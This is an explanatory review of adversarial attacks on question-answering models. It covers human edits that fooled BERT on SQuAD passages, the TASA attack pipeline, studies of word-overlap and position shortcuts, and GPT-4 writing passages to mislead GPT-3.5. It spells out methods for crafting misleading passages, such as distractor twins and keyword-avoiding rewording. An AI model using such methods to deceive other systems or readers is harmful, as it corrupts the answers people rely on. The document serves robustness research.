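A more useful control would be a set of edits that nobody designed to fool BERT. A program could shuffle the sentences at random or delete one that does not contain the answer. People could also rewrite the passages for style, without a Predict button. Someone would then have to check that the answer was still there, as in the main experiment.

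The published rates are compatible with BERT losing the answer after 5% of these harmless edits or after 30%. At 5%, most of the 36.2% would be due to the participants' skill and persistence, and BERT would be fairly reliable when nobody is trying to trick it. At 30%, the participants would have added little, and ordinary rewriting would be enough to make BERT lose the answer.

Rahurkar and colleagues also tested only one model. Some of the successful edits may have depended on chance features of the copy participants saw, as about a fifth of BERT's defeats did in the study by Bartolo and colleagues. Running the saved passages through a few retrained copies would show how many did, without any more editing.

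## Which edits fooled BERT

The overall success rate of 36.2% covers all kinds of edits. Rahurkar and colleagues sorted the successful edits into eleven types and counted each type across all ten passages and fifteen participants. They did not group the types, so the four groups in the table are not from their paper.

| Group | Type of edit | What the editor does | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging or removing sentences (56) | Splitting the answer sentence | Turns it into two or more sentences | 24 |
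| | Reordering | Puts the sentences in a different order | 15 |
| | Removing sentences | Deletes sentences but keeps the gold answer | 13 |
| | Merging sentences | Joins the answer sentence to another one | 4 |
| Rewording or lengthening (35) | Paraphrasing | Rephrases the answer sentence | 15 |
| | Synonyms | Replaces words that the answer sentence shares with the question | 10 |
| | Lengthening the answer sentence | Adds a stock phrase such as "In reality" | 6 |
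| | Confusing coreference | Makes it harder to tell which thing a word refers to | 4 |
| Adding material (21) | Distractor sentence | Adds a sentence that resembles the question | 19 |
| | Garbage strings | Adds meaningless characters | 2 |
| Misspelling (6) | Misspelling | Introduces typing errors | 6 |

The counts add up to 118, and one edited passage can count under several types. Rahurkar and colleagues also mention two successes from adding special characters, which they treat as a kind of misspelling. The six misspellings may or may not include those two. If they don't, the total is 120.

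Six of the edit types change the answer sentence by definition: splitting, merging, paraphrasing, synonyms, lengthening, and garbage strings, which participants put inside the answer sentence. These make up 61 of the 118 counted successes. Another 47 came from reordering sentences, removing sentences or adding a distractor, which leave the wording of the answer sentence unchanged. The other ten, misspellings and confusing coreference, could be inside or outside the answer sentence. Jia and Liang's AddSent never changed the answer sentence, so about half of the successes used a kind of edit that AddSent could not have made.

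### Splitting the answer sentence

Splitting has the highest count. It was also part of the edit that fooled BERT on the question of how chloroplasts are similar to mitochondria, where the participant moved the two parts of the answer sentence apart.

The following passage is invented and much shorter than SQuAD's, but the same two steps work on it.

> Chloroplasts move around inside plant cells. Strong light affects their behaviour. Chloroplasts, like mitochondria, contain their own DNA. Each daughter cell inherits some chloroplasts.

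The editor first splits the third sentence:

> Chloroplasts move around inside plant cells. Strong light affects their behaviour. Chloroplasts contain their own DNA. Mitochondria do too. Each daughter cell inherits some chloroplasts.

The next step is to separate the two parts. "Mitochondria do too" can't simply go to the end, because there it would follow the sentence about daughter cells and would mean something else. The editor therefore rewrites it so that it makes sense anywhere, and puts it first:

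> Mitochondria have DNA of their own. Chloroplasts move around inside plant cells. Strong light affects their behaviour. Chloroplasts contain their own DNA. Each daughter cell inherits some chloroplasts.

The gold answer, "contain their own DNA", is still correct, but the passage no longer states that the two things are alike. In the original, one sentence named both, compared them using "like" and gave the answer. In the edited passage, a reader has to find a fact about each and notice that the facts match. Rahurkar and colleagues write that people answer the question easily from their edited passage, but they give no figures.

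A less careful split would change the correct answer. Suppose the editor writes "Chloroplasts resemble mitochondria in one way" and moves that sentence to the front. The next sentence is about moving around inside plant cells, so the passage now seems to present movement as the resemblance. The words "contain their own DNA" are still there, but a model that answered "move around inside plant cells" would be correct.

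Even the careful version makes several changes at once. It removes the word "like", puts the question's two main nouns in different sentences, and moves them farther apart. For the real example, the paper reports only that BERT was right on the original passage and wrong on the final one. Running BERT on the intermediate version, where the sentence is split but its parts are still side by side, would show whether the split alone was enough to fool it.

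### The same sentences in a different arrangement

Reordering sentences fooled BERT 15 times. Rahurkar and colleagues note that BERT sometimes still answers correctly after this kind of edit. They suggest that it may take its answer from the sentence whose wording most closely matches the question.

That would explain why the order sometimes makes no difference, but not why reordering sometimes fooled BERT. Moving whole sentences doesn't change which words each one shares with the question, so a system that relied only on this overlap would choose the same sentence in any order. If reordering alone changed BERT's answer, the position of the sentences or their neighbours must have influenced it. But some of these edits may have worked only because the participant also did something else, such as splitting the answer sentence.

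Removing sentences fooled BERT 13 times, which is even harder to explain by a competing match elsewhere in the passage. In one example, a participant deleted everything except the answer sentence, and BERT's answer changed from right to wrong. Rahurkar and colleagues note that this did not happen with every passage and conclude that it is unclear how much context BERT needs.

When only one sentence is left, BERT cannot pick a name from a different sentence. It can only return the wrong part of the answer sentence, get the boundaries of the gold answer wrong, or return nothing. SQuAD's version of the chloroplast sentence leaves room for a real mistake because it also includes where the DNA came from. A boundary error becomes more likely in a short sentence. The paper doesn't report how many of the 13 successes reduced the passage to one sentence.

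Whether these edits preserve the answer depends on the passage. The chloroplast sentence about DNA starts with "Chloroplasts", so it makes sense in any position, or alone. The sentence before it in SQuAD begins "Their behavior". If someone keeps only that sentence, the reader can't tell whose behaviour it describes. The passage would still contain the gold answer to a question about what influences the behaviour of chloroplasts, but it would no longer mention chloroplasts.

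Merging sentences fooled BERT four times. The example joins the first two sentences of a passage on the Ottoman Empire with the word "because", which adds a causal claim that the original may not have made. The added claim is harmless if the question asks who ruled the empire, but it could change the answer to a question about why something happened. BERT failed both after splitting, which shortens the answer sentence, and after merging, which lengthens it, so sentence length alone is a poor explanation for the failures.

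### Different words for the same fact

According to Rahurkar and colleagues, participants tried paraphrasing more than any other type of edit, and it fooled BERT 15 times. In their example, the chloroplast sentence becomes "Chloroplasts contain their own DNA, as do mitochondria, which ..." This slight edit keeps the gold answer word for word and leaves both of the question's nouns in the sentence. It mainly removes the word "like" and changes the word order.

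The edit may also have obscured the answer to another SQuAD question on this passage, which asks for the ancestor of chloroplasts. In the original, the clause that begins with "which" describes the DNA and traces it to a photosynthetic bacterium that was the ancestor of chloroplasts. In the paraphrase, the clause comes directly after "mitochondria". If the participant left the rest of the sentence alone, a reader could take it to mean that mitochondria came from this bacterium, though a different passage on the same SQuAD page gives them another origin. This ambiguity doesn't affect the question about similarity.

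Replacing words with synonyms fooled BERT ten times. Participants picked words that appeared in both the question and the answer sentence, and replaced them in the answer sentence with synonyms or negated opposites ("stayed" might become "didn't leave"). In the paper's example, "his father had originally wanted" becomes "his dad had actually envisioned".

This phrase comes from a passage on SQuAD's *Nikola Tesla* page. Tesla is seriously ill, and his father promises to send him to the best engineering school if he recovers. A remark in brackets at the end of the sentence adds that his father had originally wanted him to enter the priesthood. Two questions on the page fit the example, one about what Tesla's father originally wanted him to do and one about the father's original plans. The gold answer to both is "enter the priesthood", though one crowdworker marked only "the priesthood" for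 the second.

The edit removes "father" and "originally" from around the gold answer but leaves "Tesla's father" earlier in the same sentence, right before the promise about engineering school. The words of the question now match the context of the wrong answer better than that of the right one. BERT may have answered that the father wanted to send Tesla to engineering school, which would be a natural mistake for a system that depends on shared words. This is a guess, because the paper does not report BERT's answer.

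"Actually" is also not a synonym for "originally". "Originally" made it clear that the priesthood was the earlier plan. In the edited version, only "had" shows that this plan came before the promise. The answer is still in the passage, but if the participant had also changed "had envisioned" to "envisioned", a careful reader might have hesitated between the two plans.

Participants fooled BERT six times by lengthening the answer sentence. They added phrases such as "In reality" or "Contrary to the popular incorrect belief" to its start, middle or end. Such phrases don't weaken the fact that follows. "Contrary to popular belief, chloroplasts contain their own DNA" still asserts that they do, whereas "According to popular belief", which is about as long, would leave it in doubt.

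Only four of the successful edits used confusing coreference. In the example, the original passage describes water that flowed toward the Atlantic on the eastern side and toward the Pacific in the west. The edited version begins "Water flowed towards the eastern and western sides", continues "The former flowed toward the Atlantic", and calls the western side "the latter".

A reader who wants to know where the eastern water went has to work out that "the former" means the eastern side, ignore the fact that a side can't flow, and conclude that the water reached the Atlantic. Most people could probably do this, but the edit also changes the facts slightly, because the water was originally on the eastern side and now flows towards it. A wrong answer here is weaker evidence about BERT than in any of the paper's other examples, because the edited text is confusing.

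### Added sentences, stray characters and typing errors

Distractor sentences fooled BERT 19 times, the second-highest count. The one added to the passage on the Ottoman Empire was "XYZ didn't reign over the Ottoman empire when it was at its most powerful." The question must have asked who reigned at that time, and the added sentence repeats most of it. This sentence is at the start of the passage, whereas AddSent put its sentence at the end.

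Because the sentence says that XYZ did not reign, it contradicts nothing in the passage. If BERT answered "XYZ", it chose the only name that the sentence rules out, but Rahurkar and colleagues report only that the answer was wrong. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, tested Transformer models of different sizes on AddSent's passages and named two main causes of failure, confusion over negation and the substitution of one name or thing for another.

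The two successes with garbage strings needed even less thought. One participant changed a passage to read "In macroscopic closed systems, xxxxxxx non-conservative forces act to change the internal energies". A human reader would skip the meaningless string. The edit was to passage 2, which was already one of the easier passages to attack.

A misspelling inside the gold answer can lower the score without fooling BERT, because BERT copies its answer from the passage, including any mistakes. Suppose an editor changes the gold answer to "contain thier own DNA" and BERT returns exactly that. Three of the four words match, so token F1 is 0.75, but exact match is 0. A phrase inserted in the middle of the gold answer would have a similar effect. If BERT returned "contain, in reality, their own DNA", precision would be 4/6 and recall 1, so F1 would be 0.8, and exact match would again be 0.

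The paper's example avoids this problem because the error is in another word: "Mitochondira contain their own DNA". *Adv-BERT* (2020) suggests that such errors matter to BERT because a misspelling changes how the program divides a word into pieces. It also compared the model with people, who had three seconds to spot errors in a sentence. People were less likely to notice an error in the words that mattered most to the model than in a very common word such as "the".

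A reader of the chloroplast passage would therefore have little trouble with the misspelled word. It is less clear what the rest of the sentence says, because Rahurkar and colleagues leave it out. If it still begins with "Chloroplasts, like", the meaning is unchanged. If it begins with "Mitochondira", as the capital letter suggests, the sentence is only about mitochondria, and readers have to learn from another part of the passage that chloroplasts also have their own DNA.

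Attaching special characters to the gold answer carries a similar risk. BERT returned nothing, a clear failure, but if it had returned the answer with a punctuation mark attached, a program that compared the raw text would still have counted BERT as fooled.

### Where the answer is most at risk

Rewording is the easiest way to change the answer by accident, because the same kinds of edit can make a passage false. *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation* (2021) describes how people and a program edited passages to make them false. One editor replaced a verb phrase, changing "force these children to" to "prevent these children from". Another added a restriction, changing "every day" to "every day but Sunday". People also often rephrased whole sentences to contradict the original, which the program rarely did.

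The three methods closely resemble replacing synonyms, lengthening and paraphrasing. We can't tell whether a rephrased answer sentence still means the same thing just from knowing that someone rephrased it. The 35 successes from rewording therefore depend more on the check that followed than the 21 from added material do. Most of those 21 used a distractor, and it is easy to see whether a separate sentence offers a second answer.

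Splitting is also risky when the parts end up far apart, as the invented passage shows. Reordering and removing sentences are safe only if the answer sentence names the things it is about instead of relying on pronouns. Confusing coreference is the riskiest type, because its purpose is to make references hard to follow and there is no clear point at which a difficult reference becomes ambiguous. It accounts for only four successes, so it has little effect on the overall result.

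Rahurkar and colleagues report that the human expert checked the edited passages and found that the meaning and the gold answer had survived. They do not say whether the expert rejected any passages or already knew the gold answer. A person who knows that the answer is "contain their own DNA" will look for that phrase and may not notice that a different answer now fits better. The check in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* avoided this problem by giving two people only the edited passages and the questions and having them find the answers themselves.

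### A count of successes is not a success rate

It is tempting to read the table as a ranking, with splitting as the most powerful edit and garbage strings as the weakest. But the number of successes depends on two things:

successes = number of tries × success rate.

The paper reports how many times each type of edit succeeded, but not how many times participants tried it. If they had tried splitting 60 times, paraphrasing 75 times and misspelling eight times (invented numbers), the real success counts would give success rates of 40%, 20% and 75%. Misspelling would then be the most effective of the three, despite having by far the fewest successes.

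Participants reportedly tried paraphrasing most. Splitting and distractor sentences each had more successes from fewer tries, and reordering had the same number from fewer tries, so all three must have had a higher success rate than paraphrasing. Splitting succeeded 24 times, so participants must have tried paraphrasing at least 25 times. It succeeded 15 times, a success rate of at most 60%.

Only this ranking follows from the published information, and it isn't very secure. Rahurkar and colleagues describe classifying only the successful edits, so it is unclear how they knew which type people had tried most. They may also have meant that more participants tried paraphrasing at least once than any other type of edit, in which case the comparison fails.

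Combined edits also make the counts hard to interpret. The chloroplast example combines splitting and reordering, and presumably adds one to each count. In principle, all 15 reordering successes could have come from passages where the participant also split the answer sentence, so reordering might never have fooled BERT by itself. Rahurkar and colleagues say that the edits worked best in combination, but they don't report how many successes combined two or more types.

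If there were at least 150 attempts, the overall success rate means at least 54 of them succeeded. The eleven types of edit were used 118 times in the successful passages, so each passage had, roughly, between one type on average (if there were 118 successes) and about 2.2 (if there were 54).

Some edits also fit more than one description. The coreference example turns one sentence into two, so it could count as splitting if that sentence contained the gold answer. The string "xxxxxxx" lengthens the answer sentence, as "In reality" does. Replacing three words with synonyms is close to paraphrasing. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, the people who classified edits received written instructions to choose one or more categories for each. The 2020 paper doesn't explain who assigned its labels, or whether a second person would have assigned the same ones.

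The counts also depend on how easy each edit was to make. Deleting a sentence takes a few seconds, while a good paraphrase takes more of the four minutes. Some edits are possible only in certain passages. Splitting needs an answer sentence with enough content to divide, and "the former" and "the latter" need two things to refer to. People could also reuse a method that had worked, so a few of them could have produced many of the 24 successes for splitting.

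## 2020 to 2022: tests of why BERT loses the answer

Rahurkar and colleagues suggested that BERT may take its answer from the sentence that best matches the question's words, but they didn't test this. Testing it requires making one kind of change at a time across thousands of passages. Several groups ran such experiments on SQuAD between 2018 and 2022, mostly with BERT. Many of their changes resemble the fifteen participants' edits, although the groups weren't trying to explain the 2020 results.

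### Does BERT simply pick the best match?

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, kept only the sentence in each passage that shared the most words with the question. A system that used only that sentence would score the same as before. The larger BERT model's F1 fell from 91.5% to 68.5%, so for many questions BERT had been getting the answer from other sentences.

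Word matching is also too inaccurate to produce BERT's scores. In *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018) tried a rule that picks the sentence whose words and phrases best match the question's, giving rare ones more weight. The rule found the answer sentence for 81.2% of SQuAD questions. A system that relied on it would still have to find the right span within that sentence, so it could hardly reach an F1 above 90%.

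A weaker version of the suggestion is that shared words are one of BERT's main clues. Cao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *TASA*, tested this by deleting words from the answer sentence while leaving the gold answer and the rest of the passage in place. They sorted the words that the sentence shares with the question into three kinds: names, ordinary words (such as nouns, verbs and adjectives) and function words (such as "in" and "the"). In one test they removed one kind from the sentence, and in the other they kept only that kind and the gold answer. BERT's F1 on the unedited passages was 88.23%.

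| Kind of shared word | Change in F1 when removed | Change in F1 when nothing else is left but the gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| Names | −4.17 points | −15.90 points |
| Ordinary words | −16.71 points | −1.81 points |
| Function words | −3.18 points | −22.34 points |

One example is the question "In what city is the Moscone Center located?" If only the gold answer and the ordinary words shared with the question remain, the answer sentence becomes "Was located San Francisco." BERT did almost as well on fragments like this as on real sentences, partly because a fragment leaves few wrong spans to choose from. But fragments made of names also leave few wrong spans, and BERT did much worse on them.

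BERT uses word order as well as the words that the question and passage share. When Sugawara and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence but kept the correct answer in one piece, BERT's F1 fell from 91.5% to 62.1%.

Evidence from unedited passages supports the same conclusion as the deletions. For *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020), Sen and Saffari fine-tuned BERT separately on five datasets and counted how many of the five models got each question right. The more words an answerable question shared with its passage, the more models answered it correctly. For unanswerable questions, greater overlap meant that fewer models were correct, because they tended to return an answer when the overlap was high.

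### TASA: a reworded sentence and a false twin

Cao and colleagues built an automatic attack that exploits this weakness, called TASA (Twin Answer Sentences Attack). It rewords the answer sentence to share fewer words with the question, and adds a false sentence that keeps the shared words. Here is how TASA might change the invented passage "Anna Reid designed the Corran bridge. Tom Hale painted it in 1911" for the question "Who designed the Corran bridge?"

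1. The program replaces pronouns with the names they stand for, so "it" becomes "the Corran bridge".
2. It finds the sentence with the gold answer and lists its keywords. These are the ordinary words outside the gold answer that also occur in the question, here "designed" and "bridge".
3. It hides each keyword in turn and measures how much BERT's probability for the gold answer drops:

 importance of a keyword = P(gold answer, full passage) − P(gold answer, keyword hidden).

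A keyword's importance is how much hiding it lowers the probability of the gold answer. If hiding "designed" lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.55, its importance is 0.35. Starting with the most important keyword, the program tries synonyms from WordNet and a database of paraphrases, which might produce "Anna Reid planned the Corran bridge." After each step it keeps the five versions that lower the probability of the gold answer most. Other programs then discard versions that seem to make the question unanswerable, change the meaning or read badly. The program also builds a twin of the original answer sentence by keeping the keywords, changing other names and nouns to ones of the same type, and replacing the gold answer with a false one. It adds this twin, such as "Maria Voss designed the Selby bridge," to the end of the passage.

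The right answer is still Anna Reid, because the question is about the Corran bridge. A system that relies on the word "designed" will return Maria Voss.

Cao and colleagues ran TASA on the smaller BERT model with SQuAD's development set, and also tried each half of the attack separately.

| Passages | Exact match | F1 | Number of passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 80.91% | 88.23% | 10,570 |
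| Answer sentence reworded, no twin | 54.13% | 67.68% | 5,646 |
| Twin added, answer sentence not reworded | 59.63% | 70.91% | 8,709 |
| Both | 40.06% | 50.87% | 9,559 |

Rewording lowered F1 by 20.6 points and the twin lowered it by 17.3. Together they lowered it by 37.4, almost exactly the sum. The comparison is rough because the program could not produce every kind of edit for every passage, so the rows cover different questions. Still, one would expect this result if rewording mainly lowers the gold answer's score and the twin mainly raises that of a wrong answer.

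BERT often took its wrong answer from the twin. When Cao and colleagues left the gold answer in the twin instead of replacing it, BERT's F1 was 68.91%, about the same as with no twin. BERT was apparently still taking many of its answers from the twin, but those answers were now correct.

The choice of words to replace also seems to matter. TextFooler, an earlier attack that swaps in synonyms anywhere in the passage, lowered BERT's F1 only to 78.18%, while TASA's rewording alone lowered it to 67.68%.

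The 37-point drop overstates BERT's errors, because human raters judged that the gold answer had survived in only about 79% of a sample of TASA's passages. But even if BERT scored zero on the other 21%, those passages would account for only about 18 points of the drop. TASA searches for the synonyms that do the most harm to the model it is attacking, so a writer who picked synonyms without looking at BERT's output would probably fool BERT less often.

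TASA's two halves closely match two of the edits from 2020: replacing shared words with synonyms and adding a distractor sentence. There is now good evidence that shared words are a large part of why both edits work.

### How far the answer is from the question's words

An edit can also keep the shared words in the passage but move them away from the answer. In *Look to the Right*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) measured the distance in words from the gold answer to the nearest word in its sentence that also occurs in the question. In "Anna Reid designed the Corran bridge", the distance is one because "designed" comes right after the answer, "Anna Reid".

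The smaller BERT model had an F1 between 90% and 93% when the nearest word shared with the question was one or two words from the answer, and about 82% when it was three or more away. This alone doesn't prove that distance causes errors, since sentences with distant shared words may be harder in other ways. Changing the training data gave stronger evidence. After training only on questions with a distance of one, BERT lost less than two points on those questions, but its F1 at three or more words fell to about 66%. The model had learned to locate answers using the distances in its training examples, and most distances in SQuAD are short.

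Some splits should therefore cause trouble. Suppose an editor splits "Anna Reid designed the Corran bridge while she was living in Leeds" into "Anna Reid was living in Leeds. At that time she designed the Corran bridge." The nearest word shared with the question, "designed", is now nine words from the answer instead of one. It is also in a different sentence, a case that Shinoda and colleagues did not measure.

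In the chloroplast example, by contrast, the edit does not change the distance between the answer and the nearest word shared with the question. In "Chloroplasts, like mitochondria, contain their own DNA", the word "mitochondria" comes right before the gold answer, "contain their own DNA". If the editor writes "Chloroplasts contain their own DNA" and moves the statement about mitochondria elsewhere, "Chloroplasts" comes right before the answer. Both words are in the question, so the distance is still one. If BERT fails on the edited passage, this distance cannot be the reason.

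### The order of the sentences

BERT can learn to look for answers in a particular part of the passage. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained it only on SQuAD questions with the answer in the first sentence, about a third of the training set. Its F1 was 85.81% on new questions of this kind but 12.12% on questions with the answer in a later sentence. BERT trained on the same number of randomly chosen questions had an F1 of 85.06% overall, so the smaller training set was not the cause.

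BERT trained on all of SQuAD doesn't have this bias. In the same study, its F1 was 88.68% for answers in the first sentence and 88.61% for the rest. If it did have the bias, people could usually fool it by reordering the passage to move the answer out of the first sentence.

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, offer a possible reason why this bias disappears and word matching does not. They trained BERT on questions that any of three shortcuts could solve: looking in the first sentence, looking in the sentence with the longest run of words from the question, or picking the only name of the right type. Then they tested it on questions where only one shortcut worked. BERT did best where that was the first-sentence shortcut, but the other two also helped, so it had learned a mixture of all three.

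They also varied the number of counterexamples in the training data. The easier a shortcut was to learn, the fewer counterexamples BERT needed to do as well on questions where the shortcut failed as on questions where it worked. For the harder shortcuts, adjusting the share of counterexamples was not enough to close that gap. In SQuAD, two thirds of the answers are counterexamples to the first-sentence shortcut, which is apparently enough.

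If position matters little, shuffling a passage's sentences should lower BERT's score only slightly. Sugawara and colleagues tried this with the larger BERT model, and its F1 on the original SQuAD fell only from 91.5% to 90.3%. Sen and Saffari found a bigger drop for the smaller model on SQuAD 2.0, from 75.6% to 70.5%. The larger model lost only 1.2 points on SQuAD 2.0 too, so the dataset does not explain the difference.

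These averages are for random orders, while the participants in 2020 needed only one order that fooled BERT for each passage. A passage of five sentences, the average in SQuAD's development set, has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, and some may fool BERT even if most don't. But the participants had no time to try many. If 5% of random orders fool BERT, it takes about 300 attempts to get the 15 successes that Rahurkar and colleagues counted for reordering. The participants made at most about 326 attempts of all kinds. Either they were good at choosing orders, a few passages were unusually fragile, or another edit, such as splitting, caused many of those successes.

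### When only the answer sentence is left

Most SQuAD questions can be answered from one sentence of the passage. Min and colleagues read 50 questions and judged that 49 were answerable, 45 of those (92%) from a single sentence. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%.

BERT does better, on average, when it sees only the sentence containing the answer. In a test by Cao and colleagues, removing the other sentences raised its exact match from 80.91% to 83.70% and its F1 from 88.23% to 91.10%. This makes sense if the other sentences mostly supply wrong candidates. It also seems to make it harder to explain why BERT failed for the participant who deleted everything but the answer sentence.

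But an average gain can hide individual losses. Min and colleagues trained DCN+, one of the best networks before BERT, once on full passages and once on answer sentences alone. The second version had the higher F1, 85.1% against 83.1%, yet it missed 7% of the questions that the first had answered correctly. Suppose BERT also loses 7% of its right answers when only the answer sentence is left. The chance that this happens for at least one of ten passages is

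1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52.

So it isn't surprising that the 2020 experiment turned up such a case, or that it did not happen with every passage.

Some of these losses may not be reading errors. Min and colleagues examined 50 answers that failed exact match even though DCN+ was given only the sentence containing the answer. Of these, 58% were correct but worded differently from the gold answer. In another 34%, DCN+ misread a complicated sentence or question. If the 2020 interface required an exact match, BERT could have answered correctly in different words in some of the 13 successes from removing sentences.

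In other cases the deletion may have removed something a reader needs. Min and colleagues discuss a SQuAD passage that names a doctrine, uniformitarianism, in one sentence and explains in the next what "this theory" states. The question gives the explanation and asks for the name. Deleting the second sentence leaves the gold answer in the passage but removes the explanation of what the doctrine is.

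### Misspellings and changed words

Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2021), in *Evaluating Neural Model Robustness for Machine Comprehension*, compared changes to characters, words and sentences, without ever altering the gold answer. They tested a larger version of BERT and the older BiDAF network with improved word vectors called ELMo.

| Change to the passage | Errors by BERT | Errors by BiDAF with ELMo |
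|---|---|---|
| None | 1,732 | 3,732 |
| 25% of characters replaced by lookalikes | 4,028 | 7,879 |
| 25% of words replaced by words with similar vectors | 2,981 | 5,039 |
| Sentences without the gold answer paraphrased | 1,766 | 3,737 |

The lookalikes are characters from other alphabets that people can't tell from the originals. A program treats them as different characters, so a familiar word becomes an unknown one. BERT made more than twice as many errors with them, but when Wu and colleagues made the same change in half of the training examples, its errors fell from 4,028 to 1,931. So BERT has trouble with odd spellings mostly because it was trained on too few of them. The participants in 2020 misspelled far less than a quarter of a passage, so they must have changed a word that mattered, or chosen a passage where BERT already had low confidence in its answer.

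The word changes are harder to interpret. In a sample of 100 edited passages, only 65% kept their meaning. In one, "microscopic conservative forces" became "insects conservative troops". Some of BERT's 2,981 errors are therefore on passages that no longer made sense. Training on similar passages hardly helped, as one would expect if the information is gone.

Paraphrasing had almost no effect, but the program did not reword the sentence containing the answer, so this does not conflict with the results for TASA. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues removed each word of the passage in turn to find the five that mattered most to BERT's answer, then had the program paraphrase the text without using them. Many of these words also appeared in the question. On 1,000 questions, F1 fell from 89.96% to 84.55%.

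Their printed example shows how this can go wrong. The question is "Who led the Broncos with 105 receptions?" The original passage credits Demaryius Thomas with 105 receptions, but the paraphrase omits the number and keeps only his yards and touchdowns. BERT wrongly answered "Emmanuel Sanders", who caught 76 passes according to the passage. A person reading the paraphrase would also have trouble telling who made 105 receptions.

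Wu and colleagues also found that the type of question and the length of BERT's answer were the best predictors of an error on an altered passage, with longer answers more often wrong. The passages in the 2020 experiment came with different kinds of questions, which may partly explain why success rates ranged from 10% to 64%.

### A rough comparison with harmless edits

Together, these experiments partly make up for the missing control group in the 2020 study. A program shuffled sentences, deleted the other sentences or paraphrased them without targeting BERT's weaknesses, and none of these edits changed BERT's average score much.

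BERT's exact match rose by 2.79 points when only the answer sentence was left, but this average doesn't show how many right answers became wrong. It only limits how many could have. BERT had originally missed 19.09% of the questions. If it then got all of those right, it must have lost 19.09 − 2.79 = 16.3 points from the 80.91% it had answered correctly, or about 20% of them. The real share is probably much lower, because BERT is unlikely to have corrected every earlier mistake.

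The 36.2% success rate in 2020 is therefore well above what these harmless edits would produce, so the participants' choice of edits and their chance to try again must have contributed a good deal. However, this comparison covers only changes outside the answer sentence. None of these experiments had people reword the answer sentence for ordinary reasons.

### Splitting still has no test of its own

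The table lists the closest test for each type of edit from 2020.

| Edit | Closest test on BERT | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Cao and colleagues: shared words replaced | F1 down 20.6 points |
| Distractor sentence | Cao and colleagues: false twin added | F1 down 17.3 points |
| Misspelling | Wu and colleagues: lookalike characters | 2.3 times as many errors, from much heavier changes |
| Paraphrasing | Wu and colleagues: important words avoided | F1 down 5.4 points, but some answers may be lost |
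| Reordering | Sugawara and colleagues, Sen and Saffari: random order | F1 down 1.2 to 5.1 points |
| Removing sentences | Cao and colleagues: answer sentence alone | F1 up 2.9 points |
| Lengthening the answer sentence | Sen and Saffari: a filler word added to the question | F1 down 6.1 points |
| Splitting, merging, confusing coreference, garbage strings | None | |

Only two of the edits, swapping in synonyms and adding distractor sentences, have a tested explanation that closely fits them. The test for lengthening fits only loosely, because it added a filler word ("really", "definitely" or "actually") to the question instead of the passage.

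Splitting produced the most successes in 2020, but none of these studies split an answer sentence without changing anything else. The most plausible explanation is that BERT had little training in combining sentences. If one sentence is enough to answer about 92% of SQuAD's answerable questions, a model trained on SQuAD seldom has to connect two. It hardly has to follow pronouns either. When Sugawara and colleagues deleted the personal and possessive pronouns from the passages, BERT's F1 fell only from 91.5% to 91.2%.

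Splitting the answer sentence in two often makes both skills necessary. In "Anna Reid was living in Leeds. At that time she designed the Corran bridge", the name is in one sentence, the question's words are in the other, and only "she" connects them. If BERT fails because it had too little training on such passages, fine-tuning it on them should make it much harder to fool this way, as training on lookalike characters did for odd spellings.

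## 2023 to 2026: edited passages and larger models

BERT learned question answering from SQuAD, where one sentence usually contains everything needed to answer a question. Large language models such as GPT-4 learn from far more varied text and can answer questions about a passage without fine-tuning on SQuAD, so they might not share BERT's weaknesses. In 2023, Levy and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 edit passages to mislead an older model, GPT-3.5, and then answer questions about the edited passages itself.

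### A model as the editor

Levy and colleagues based the edits on weaknesses that others had found in BERT and similar systems. Each passage went through five steps.

1. GPT-4 writes a distractor sentence that answers a slightly different question.
2. It writes longer versions of this sentence, for example by adding a second sentence that elaborates on the first.
3. A program tries each version at the start and at the end of the passage.
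4. GPT-4 inserts words between the gold answer and the nearest word that also occurs in the question.
5. It rewrites the text around the answer without the question's words, apart from names.

The first step closely resembles AddSent. The sample distractors in GPT-4's instructions even use AddSent's stock answers, "Central Park" and "Jeff Dean".

Most steps produced several candidate edits, and the program kept the one that misled GPT-3.5 most. It estimated GPT-3.5's confidence from p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probabilities of the first three tokens of its answer:

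confidence = p₁ + √p₂ + ⁴√p₃.

The first token matters most. If its probability falls from 1 to 0.81, the confidence drops by 0.19, while the same fall in the third token lowers it by only 0.05. The program then gave the confidence a plus sign if the answer was right and a minus sign if it was wrong. Suppose three edits score 2.6, 1.9 and −2.2. The third is the most misleading, because GPT-3.5 is wrong and fairly confident. (Levy and colleagues write that they chose the highest score, which would be the least misleading edit, but this is presumably a slip.)

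One SQuAD question asks what year the V&A, a London museum, received the Talbot Hughes collection. In the original passage, one sentence gives both the collection's name and the year, 1913. GPT-4 added a distractor at the start of the passage, "In 1998, the V&A received the Picasso collection." It also split the answer sentence, so the collection's name now comes two sentences after the year. Splitting had the most successes in the 2020 experiment, but here it is combined with a distractor, so its separate effect is unknown.

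The table gives the results for the 247 SQuAD passages that passed a manual check. Inclusion match is the share of responses that contain the gold answer. It suits models that reply in full sentences, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose F1 was low even on unedited passages.

| Model | F1, unedited | F1, edited | Inclusion match, unedited | Inclusion match, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (the target) | 80.5% | 44.0% | 83.4% | 42.9% |
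| GPT-4 (the editor) | 87.4% | 69.8% | 95.6% | 75.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.9% | 28.7% | 81.7% | 62.7% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 91.5% | 76.7% | 86.2% | 72.0% |

GPT-3.5's performance fell about twice as much as any other model's, as expected, since its answers were used to choose the edits. But the edits also misled models whose answers were not used to choose them, including the model that wrote them.

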